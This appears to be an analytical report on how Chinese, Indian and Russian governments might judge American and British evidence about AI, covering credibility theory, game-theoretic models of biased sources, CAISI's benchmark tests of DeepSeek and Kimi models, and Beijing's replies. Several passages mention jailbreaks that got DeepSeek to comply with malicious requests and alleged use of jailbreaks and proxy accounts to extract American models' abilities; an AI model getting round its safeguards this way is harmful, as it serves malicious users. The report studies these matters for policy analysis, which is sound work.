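# Would Rival Governments Trust American and British Evidence About AI?

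## What makes evidence believable to a rival government

The parties to any international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) need to agree on how much computing power each country has for training and running AI systems, what its best systems can do, and how fast both are changing. Most of the public figures come from a few American and British organisations. The governments that would have to act on these figures include China's and Russia's, which are rivals of the United States, and others such as India's, which belong to neither the American nor the Chinese camp on AI. Whether those governments believe a figure depends partly on how good it is, but also on who produced it, how they produced it, and what they seem to want.

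### The main producers

Epoch AI, an American research nonprofit, began in 2021 as a group of volunteers and aims to describe the field of AI "from a neutral perspective", according to its *Making sense of AI*. It keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, with estimates of the compute used to train them. It also estimates how much compute the leading companies rent or use, in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the computing speed of a company's mix of AI chips.

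METR, another American nonprofit, measures how well AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) do work ranging from small software edits to AI research. More recently, its staff have studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compiles data on AI research, investment, regulation and public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a steering committee of academic and industry experts that has tracked the field since 2017.

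Two producers of this evidence are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, particularly for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyber attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does similar work and also tests foreign models. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre's official name changed to match. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks assessing "U.S. and adversary SI systems" and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A Chinese official can therefore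 see CAISI's loyalties in its stated tasks.

These organisations also work with one another. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of AI development, a software benchmark built for METR, and consulting for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI is one of METR's donors. None of this is improper, but it means that when a foreign ministry finds the same number in an American index and a British government paper, both may rely on a single estimate.

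### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Accurate evidence does not always persuade. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why decision makers so often ignore research that scientists produce for them, and distinguishes three judgements an audience makes. Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information meets scientific and technical standards, or more simply whether it believes the claim, given who made it and how. Salience is whether the information bears on a choice the audience faces. Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the process was fair and took its interests into account. Each audience judges for itself, so the same report can seem legitimate in London and illegitimate in Beijing.

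Cash and colleagues argue that research has to reach a minimum level of credibility, salience and legitimacy before it influences decisions. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed, says more cautiously that efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three together. In one of their examples, the Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. Its intended readers, the governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored the result. In another, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had trouble with legitimacy. Its founders had concentrated on credibility, through peer review and strict vetting of participants, and developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives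 from their part of the world.

An estimate about AI could divide opinion in the same way. Chinese officials might think an American estimate of China's chip stock is roughly right and still object that Americans chose what to count, consulted nobody in China, and published the number to justify export controls. Conversely, specialists might distrust the numbers from a committee with members from every region, even if everyone accepted its procedure.

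Few officials can check a compute estimate themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that people in that position judge credibility "by proxy", using the process, the names of the participants and the past record of the organisations involved. For a rival government, the producer's nationality is another obvious proxy. Cash and colleagues also note that opponents of a finding's implications emphasise its uncertainty. Nearly all AI estimates have wide margins of error, so any government that dislikes one can readily do the same. Involving officials in the work makes it more relevant to them, but it may also convince outsiders that politics has shaped the science.

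The research behind this scheme concerned water management in the United States, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. The parties in those cases had competing interests but were not military rivals. The three judgements are therefore better treated as questions to ask about a figure than as a tested prediction of how Washington or Beijing will receive it.

### What a known bias does to a message

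Game theorists have looked more closely at motive. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such a message "cheap talk" when it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it.

Suppose only an American sender knows the capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's, and every lag from 0 to 20 months is equally likely. A Chinese receiver wants to act on the true lag, but the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were two months longer. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, the sender would add two months to each. The receiver would foresee this and subtract two, the sender would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

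Vaguer messages can still be credible, but the most the sender can credibly convey is whether the lag is under or over six months. The receiver then acts on the average of that range, which is three months or thirteen. When the lag is exactly six months, the sender wants the receiver to act on eight, which is equally far from three and thirteen. The sender therefore does better with the lower message when the lag is under six months and the higher one when it is over six, so it has no reason to lie. If the sender's bias grows to five months, the dividing line falls to zero and no message conveys anything.

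Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern is general. The sender reports only the range that contains the truth, and (under some further assumptions) messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. So moderate bias first makes a source less precise. A Chinese official who dismisses an American claim that the lag is "exactly nine months" could still reasonably conclude that it is more than trivial.

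All of this assumes that the receiver cannot verify the message, which is only sometimes true of evidence about AI. Any government with the hardware can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and rerun a published test on it, so a false score could be exposed. Estimates of how many chips a company owns are much harder to verify.

### Why impartiality may not be enough

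In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) found a difficulty with the natural remedy for a biased source, which is to use an unbiased one. He studied mediators who warn one party that the other will fight. In his model, player 1 is content with the present division of some prize, and player 2 may be willing to fight for more. The mediator has imperfect information about player 2's resolve and can pass it on to player 1, who then decides how much to concede. Player 1 concedes less if she hears that player 2 is weak, which raises the risk of conflict, and more if she hears that player 2 is strong, which lowers it.

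A mediator who favours neither side and wants only to prevent conflict has a reason to tell player 1 that player 2 is strong in every case. In Kydd's illustrative example, player 2 is as likely to be weak as strong, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. When that information suggests player 2 is probably weak, Kydd's formulas give a 20% chance of conflict if the mediator tells the truth and about 3% if the mediator lies. Player 1 can work this out too, so she learns nothing from the mediator. To be believed, the mediator must care enough about player 1's share of the prize to regret a needless concession. In this example, the mediator must care at least about four-fifths as much as player 1 does.

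Kydd opens with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. This was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that the Russian warning was credible because Russia was on Serbia's side. He acknowledges another account, in which Russia's interests had already diverged from Milosevic's and the threat of invasion mattered little.

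A neutral source is usually understood as one whose reports do not depend on which country the result favours. Kydd's peace-loving mediator meets that definition and still has a motive to mislead. An organisation that wanted above all to slow AI development would have a similar motive to make systems sound more dangerous than they are, whoever built them. METR's stated mission is to publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and an official in Beijing or New Delhi could suspect it of a bias towards alarm without thinking it pro-American. The comparison is limited, because Kydd's model covers only one of the things that mediators do and concerns warnings about a country's will to fight, not AI estimates.

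The model also implies that bad news is most persuasive when it comes from someone on the listener's own side. A Chinese institute that shares Beijing's ambitions should find it easier than CAISI to convince Beijing that China is behind. Kydd expects such messengers to be scarce, because the people closest to one side usually have the least new information about the other.

A second argument for biased sources is that a source is most believable when it speaks against its own known bias. This idea is often attributed to Kydd, who credits it to Calvert (1985), *The value of biased information*. Calvert's advisers recommend each option with a fixed probability, tilted towards a favourite, instead of calculating what to say, so a listener learns a great deal from a recommendation against the favourite. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, extended the argument to foreign policy,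 arguing that when an adviser known to favour a policy unexpectedly recommends against it, a leader learns of dangers that a neutral adviser's opinion would not have revealed. The equivalent for AI is a finding against interest, a result that is unwelcome to the body or country that publishes it.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a known bias should matter. Suppose that a rival government thinks it equally likely that its capability lag is large or small. It then reads a report, and it knows how often this kind of source says "large" in each situation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the revised belief in a large lag: divide the chance of getting this report if the lag is large by the sum of that chance and the chance of getting the same report if the lag is small. (The rule takes this simple form because the government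 began at even odds.)

| Source and report | Chance of this report if the lag is large | Chance if the lag is small | Belief in a large lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral source reports "large" | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Biased source reports "large" | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Biased source reports "small" | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral source reports "small" | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The biased source is just as good as the neutral one at recognising a large lag. Its report of "large" raises the government's belief in a large lag only from 50% to 56%, because it would probably have reported "large" even if the lag were small. Its report of "small" raises belief in a small lag from 50% to 75%. A neutral source's report would raise it to 90%, but the biased source sometimes reports "small" by mistake when the lag is large. A finding against a source's interest is more convincing the less often the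 source makes that kind of mistake. If this source mistook a large lag for a small one only 1% of the time, its report of "small" would raise belief in a small lag to 97%.

The percentages in the table depend on what the government thinks of the source, which may have little to do with the source's real record. If Beijing thinks a neutral group is biased, the group's report of "large" takes Beijing's estimate to 56%. If Beijing thinks the group is equally likely to be neutral or biased, the same report takes the estimate to 69%.

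It may also be unclear which way a source leans. An American official who wants to celebrate American technology would like China's lag to look large, while one who wants a bigger budget or tighter export controls may prefer to say China is close behind. If the rival thinks the two slants are equally likely and equally strong, either report moves its belief only to 60%, and neither result clearly counts as a finding against the source's interest.

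A repeated finding adds less evidence than it appears to. Two neutral sources that independently conclude "large" would raise the government's belief to 99%, but if the second source only repeats the first, the belief stays at 90%. The links among the American and British producers therefore matter.

A report can even make a rival government less likely to believe the report's claim. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, looked for circumstances in which a rational voter would think better of a favored candidate after receiving negative information, as voters had in earlier studies. In the lag example, this happens if the government expects the source to announce a large lag more often when the lag is small than when it is large, perhaps to discourage a competitor who is catching up. With the table's 90% and 70%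 swapped, a report of "large" lowers belief in a large lag to 44%.

### Reading a government's response

Outsiders cannot observe any of these beliefs, only what a government does with a figure. The possible responses fall roughly into five kinds.

| Response | What an outsider can observe | Explanations other than belief or disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the figure | Officials, state media or official reports repeat it | It makes the country look good, or it helps a ministry to ask for money |
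| Disputing it | Officials reject the number, the method or the producer's motives | The number is accurate but embarrassing, or the objection is to the process |
| Staying silent | No official comment on a prominent figure | Nobody noticed, nobody cared, or officials accept it and would rather not say so |
| Building a rival measurement | The state funds or endorses its own index, test or count | Prestige, or a wish to control the terms of comparison |
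| Relying on it in policy | The figure appears in a law, a plan, a budget or a negotiating position | No better figure exists, or officials needed a reason for a decision already made |

Governments have reasons to misstate what they think. Kydd notes that a state in a dispute gains by claiming to be resolute whether or not it is, so its claims are weak evidence of its resolve. Government statements about AI have the same weakness, and the incentive to misstate can point either way. A government that is behind may deny it to avoid looking weak, or insist on it to argue that limits should fall on the leader first. Some governments also have their own intelligence on a rival's chips and models, so when their officials quote a public estimate, they may be using it in place of a classified number they trust more.

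The rule the rival used to weigh a report also works for someone watching the rival. Suppose, for illustration, that a government disputes an unwelcome figure 95% of the time when it privately doubts it, and 80% of the time when it privately accepts it but wants to keep up appearances. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a denial should move only to 54% in favour of real doubt. Now suppose that governments build a figure into policy 40% of the time when they accept it and 10% of the time when they doubt it. An observer who starts again from even odds and sees the figure in policy should move to 80% in favour of acceptance, which still leaves a one in five chance that the government doubts it. Reliance is better evidence than a press statement because a government that bases a budget or a treaty position on a number it thinks is wrong risks serious harm to itself, while a false denial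 carries almost no risk.

Better evidence of what leaders privately believed tends to come years later, from memoirs and archives, but even that evidence has limits. Two years after the Falklands War, Alexander Haig, who had been the American envoy, published Galtieri's answer to him that the British would not fight. Galtieri chose what to tell Haig, so his answer may not show what he believed.

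## US government tests of Chinese models and Beijing's replies

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the most direct evidence the American government publishes about a rival's AI. CAISI has tried to reassure readers who doubt its impartiality by choosing its tests in advance, publishing its settings and reproducing one of the other side's numbers. Outsiders can check some results, but others depend on questions CAISI keeps secret.

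### The first two reports

The series began on 30 September 2025 with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed American investors that January. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

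Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An official in Beijing could reasonably suppose that Lutnick would have said much the same if the results had been closer. His remarks therefore added no evidence beyond the scores, and they gave suspicious readers a reason to discount the scores.

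CAISI published its next evaluation that December, without remarks from Lutnick. It covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector. The model scored 93.1% on one set of contest mathematics problems, the highest of the seven models compared and just above GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI. It scored 40% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also measured political censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

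### How CAISI arrived at a lag of eight months

On 1 May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro (V4 for short), an open-weight model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assigns every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

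probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the fit accounts for how hard each task was, CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests. The method simplifies heavily, since a model that is good at mathematics and bad at hacking gets a single number somewhere in between.

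CAISI rates ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error under 30 points. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 nearly always solves a task, GPT-5.5 has almost no room to do better, so the difference in ability hardly appears in their success rates.

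To convert points into months, CAISI plotted ability against release date and fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The margins of error cover statistical uncertainty in the fit but not the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more here.

CAISI contrasted its estimate that V4 was eight months behind the frontier with DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. But DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek's estimate therefore differs from CAISI's by two to five months, not six. McGuire,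 who argues for tighter export controls on chips, readily accepted the Chinese company's admission against its own interest, calling it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

### Three tests account for most of the gap

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks. The last column below subtracts V4's score from GPT-5.5's.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
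|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and research-style science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve contest mathematics problems | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve contest mathematics problems | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve contest mathematics problems | 99% | 96% | 3 |
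| PortBench | Rewrite command-line tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Work out the rules behind abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points on the six widely used benchmarks and by an average of 35 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. It does very slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the six common benchmarks but about 16 points worse on the other three. Someone who saw only the common benchmarks would place V4 level with a model two months old, as DeepSeek's results do.

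The size of the gap also depends on the weighting. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and weights benchmarks equally within each area. CTF-Archive-Diamond is V4's only cyber test, ARC-AGI-2 is its only abstract reasoning test, and PortBench makes up half of software engineering. If the rule applies to the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on, these three carry half the total weight, and the average gap is about 20 points. Weighting all nine equally would also be defensible, and would reduce the gap to 14 points.

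CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used its statistical model to estimate the rest, so the largest gap in the table is also partly inferred.

### What a Chinese laboratory could check

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests, meaning that the testers keep the questions secret. They do this to avoid contamination, which happens when published questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well by remembering answers. CAISI describes both sets as uncontaminated, though it notes that a few third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4's poor results on them fit the view that its scores on public tests overstate its ability.

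The same secrecy prevents DeepSeek from checking the tests for ambiguous questions, scoring mistakes or tasks that happen to suit American models. Readers who distrust CAISI cannot independently check the results that matter most.

CAISI's own table gives a reason to doubt that contamination explains the whole pattern. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 749 points overall, close to V4's 800. It trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on average on the six common tests and by 38 on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Technical problems left it without an ARC-AGI-2 score. This small American model has nearly the same profile as V4. Both may have seen the public questions in training, but it is at least as likely that several of the public tests have become too easy to separate a good model from the best ones. If so, the hard tests measure a real gap, and a hard public test should show it too.

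Since V4 is open-weight, a Chinese laboratory can rerun the common tests on it. CAISI published the type of chips it used, followed DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave the computing budget for the agent tests. It also disclosed that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 challenges on a training platform developed by Arizona State University, and a laboratory could attempt a similar test if it knew which ones CAISI had chosen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private American organisation, holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so a suspicious developer could in principle ask it for a second run. Only CAISI can run PortBench, which it has promised to describe in more detail.

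Checking GPT-5.5's scores would be harder, because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. CAISI can download V4 and test it without asking, while a Chinese institute would need an American company's permission to test GPT-5.5. China's Ministry of Commerce complained in September 2026 that some American AI companies set broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, according to the translation in the National Law Review. China's practice of releasing model weights makes its models easier to examine and criticise.

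CAISI anticipated two obvious complaints. The first is that it picked the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI answers that it committed to the whole suite before seeing the results. If that is true, it did not choose tests after the fact, but the suite could still have favoured American strengths from the start. The second complaint is that CAISI ran V4 incorrectly. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a basic fault in the set-up unlikely. However, GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so the matching score is weaker evidence that CAISI ran V4 correctly on PortBench, where the model works through a long task with software that CAISI chose.

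In the V4 report, CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. In September 2025, CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. A reader in Beijing can take the reversal as some evidence that CAISI publishes what it measures, even when the result is unwelcome in Washington.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

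Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint report on the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The report's main benchmark was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed and made public. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack.

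Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome in such an attack is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the leading American models.

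The evaluators also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

ExploitBench is public, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reports, so a laboratory in Beijing or New Delhi can rerun the test behind the 32% figure. The secrecy objection therefore does not apply to it. The 44-point gap on this hard public test is similar to the gaps V4 showed on the secret ones. This gives some support to CAISI's assessment, though it concerns a different model and only one subject.

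Chinese testers still cannot reproduce the American models' scores. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with the companies' safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do without refusing, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. A Chinese institute that tested those versions might report a smaller gap between American and Chinese models, because the American models would decline some of the tasks. Each side could then accuse the other of error even though both had published accurate numbers.

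The evaluators disclosed other limits. They called the results preliminary and ran only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers built in a route for the attacker.

Britain's part in the test may not reassure Beijing much, because the two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and their joint report is a single piece of evidence. UK AISI's separate work is a more useful check, since it comes from a second government using its own tasks. UK AISI tested V4 and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and, according to The Decoder, estimates the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. That estimate covers only cyber ability, so it does not contradict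 CAISI's estimate of eight months.

The political setting was less helpful, because in the same week the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The Decoder suggested that the test results supported the charge. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would learn general skills but little about attacks, which is roughly Kimi K3's profile. This is plausible but far from conclusive. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking skills, and V4, from a different company, was nearly as far behind on abstract puzzles and software as on cyber. Still, a Chinese official would have seen the US government publish test results on Moonshot's model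 and accuse the company of copying within days of each other.

### Who controls CAISI

CAISI's leadership has been unstable in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head. The Kimi K3 report appeared a few days after Fall left.

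CAISI's publishing has been just as unsettled. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the report and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI still published its report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, six weeks later. By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre (by then called CAISSI) had stopped publishing its research.

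Members of both American parties objected, but their reasons would not reassure Beijing. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, and praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in an August letter to Lutnick that CAISI no longer published its findings on censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The V4 and Kimi K3 reports contain no censorship scores. A Chinese reader might well think the reports are better without them, because a score for agreeing with Communist Party talking points depends on American judgements about which talking points are false or misleading.

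The reporting lines are a more serious problem for CAISI's standing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce Department official told the site that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to manage the centre jointly with him. Three senior CAISI officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men. Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. If the account is right, he was helping to oversee CAISI in July while publicly accusing the company whose model it was testing.

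The documented interference concerns who runs the centre and what it may publish, and none of these reports alleges that anybody changed a score. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might later alter or mute findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Before the reported moves, Transformer found that testing was continuing and that CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

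Officials can mislead readers by choosing which tests to publish, even when every test is honest. Suppose, as with the neutral source in the earlier table, that a test shows a large lag 90% of the time when the lag is large and 10% of the time when it is small. Officials commission five independent tests and publish only one that shows a large lag. Even if the lag is small, at least one of the five will show a large lag 41% of the time. A rival who knows about this selection and starts at even odds should end up 71% sure of a large lag, compared with 90% if there had been only one test. CAISI's promise to fix its benchmarks in advance protects readers against this kind of selection within a report. Only a commitment to publish every report would protect them against officials who hold back whole reports.

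### Beijing's replies

No Chinese official appears to have responded to CAISI's scores by name, although a remark at a press briefing could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. The closest response came four days after the Kimi K3 report, when American officials were threatening sanctions over distillation. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce argued that Chinese companies released their models very close in time to the American frontier models. The spokesperson added that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities, and singled out front-end coding, the building of the parts of software that users see.

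This does not really contradict CAISI. Two companies can release models in the same month even if one company's model is only as capable as the other's was eight months earlier. Also, none of CAISI's nine benchmarks for V4 tested front-end coding. The ministry disputed the impression that China was behind, but it did not dispute any measurement.

Beijing has been far more direct about distillation. The White House first made the accusation formally in April 2026, when Kratsios wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba,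 and listed the American models each had targeted. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. They also criticized DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data obtained through malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

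China's commerce and foreign ministries both replied to the US advisory the next day. The commerce ministry said the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), which also gives the Chinese text. Chen and Li (2026) went further in the state newspaper Global Times, writing in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the foreign ministry did not address any of the advisory's details, including the allegations against each company, the account of how they routed their requests, and the claim that they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among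 teams.

Both criticisms have some merit. The agencies made specific claims, but American companies hold much of the evidence that could prove them, such as records of who queried which American model. This leaves a reader abroad in the same position as with PortBench. The Chinese companies could have used their own records to contest a particular allegation, but as far as The Next Web knew, none had. The commerce ministry's denial is also narrower than it sounds. It rejected the "industrial-scale" charge, then defended distillation as a neutral and common technique. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes the same tension in the July statement, which denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries did so widely.

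The foreign ministry's reply reveals even less about what Beijing believes. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. If a spokesperson would reject a document without reading it, observers can't judge the strength of its evidence from the rejection. The commerce ministry's reply is a slightly better guide because it discusses the subject at some length.

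The commerce ministry's reply dealt more with American motives than with the evidence. The ministry objected that security agencies had issued the advisory, which it said tied the interests of a few companies to national security and used the state to interfere in ordinary business. It said the United States aimed to monopolize computing power and suppress competitors. Liu Wei, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that Washington was trying to manufacture a reason for further sanctions. Better evidence would not answer these objections, because they concern legitimacy more than credibility. They would apply equally to CAISI, whose September 2025 report Lutnick presented as proof that relying on foreign AI was a mistake.

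The commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard, arguing that American companies distil Chinese models and that Washington calls this an attack only when Chinese companies do it. American officials can partly answer this, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, while the advisory accuses Chinese companies of getting round access controls on closed models. The ministry did not discuss this distinction. The Next Web calls it real but narrower than Washington's framing suggests, and adds that American laboratories face lawsuits over their own use of other people's data.

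The ministry cited American companies' own reports on their research to support its claim that they distil Chinese models. In July it had also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that opposed cutting off Chinese open-weight models. Beijing readily accepts American evidence that comes from private companies and counts against Washington, just as McGuire accepted DeepSeek's concession, and neither had to trust the other side's government to do so.

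The commerce ministry ended its September reply by offering to discuss AI with Washington in the intergovernmental dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold, on principles of "equality, mutual benefit, and win-win cooperation". In the same paragraph it promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

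## Stanford's AI Index in Chinese, Indian and Russian hands

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) was far more favorable to China than CAISI's tests. It put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and described the performance gap as "effectively closed". Chinese state media reported the Stanford findings within days, while Chinese officials appear never to have mentioned CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. State media may have trusted a university more than a government office, or may simply have liked the result.

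### Who makes the index

The index began within the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford project. Seven of the 18 members of the 2026 steering committee have posts at Stanford. Members also come from universities in Sweden and Australia, but none lists an affiliation with a Chinese, Indian or Russian institution. Several have ties to AI companies, including James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Elham Tabassi, who joined this year, was previously chief AI adviser at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

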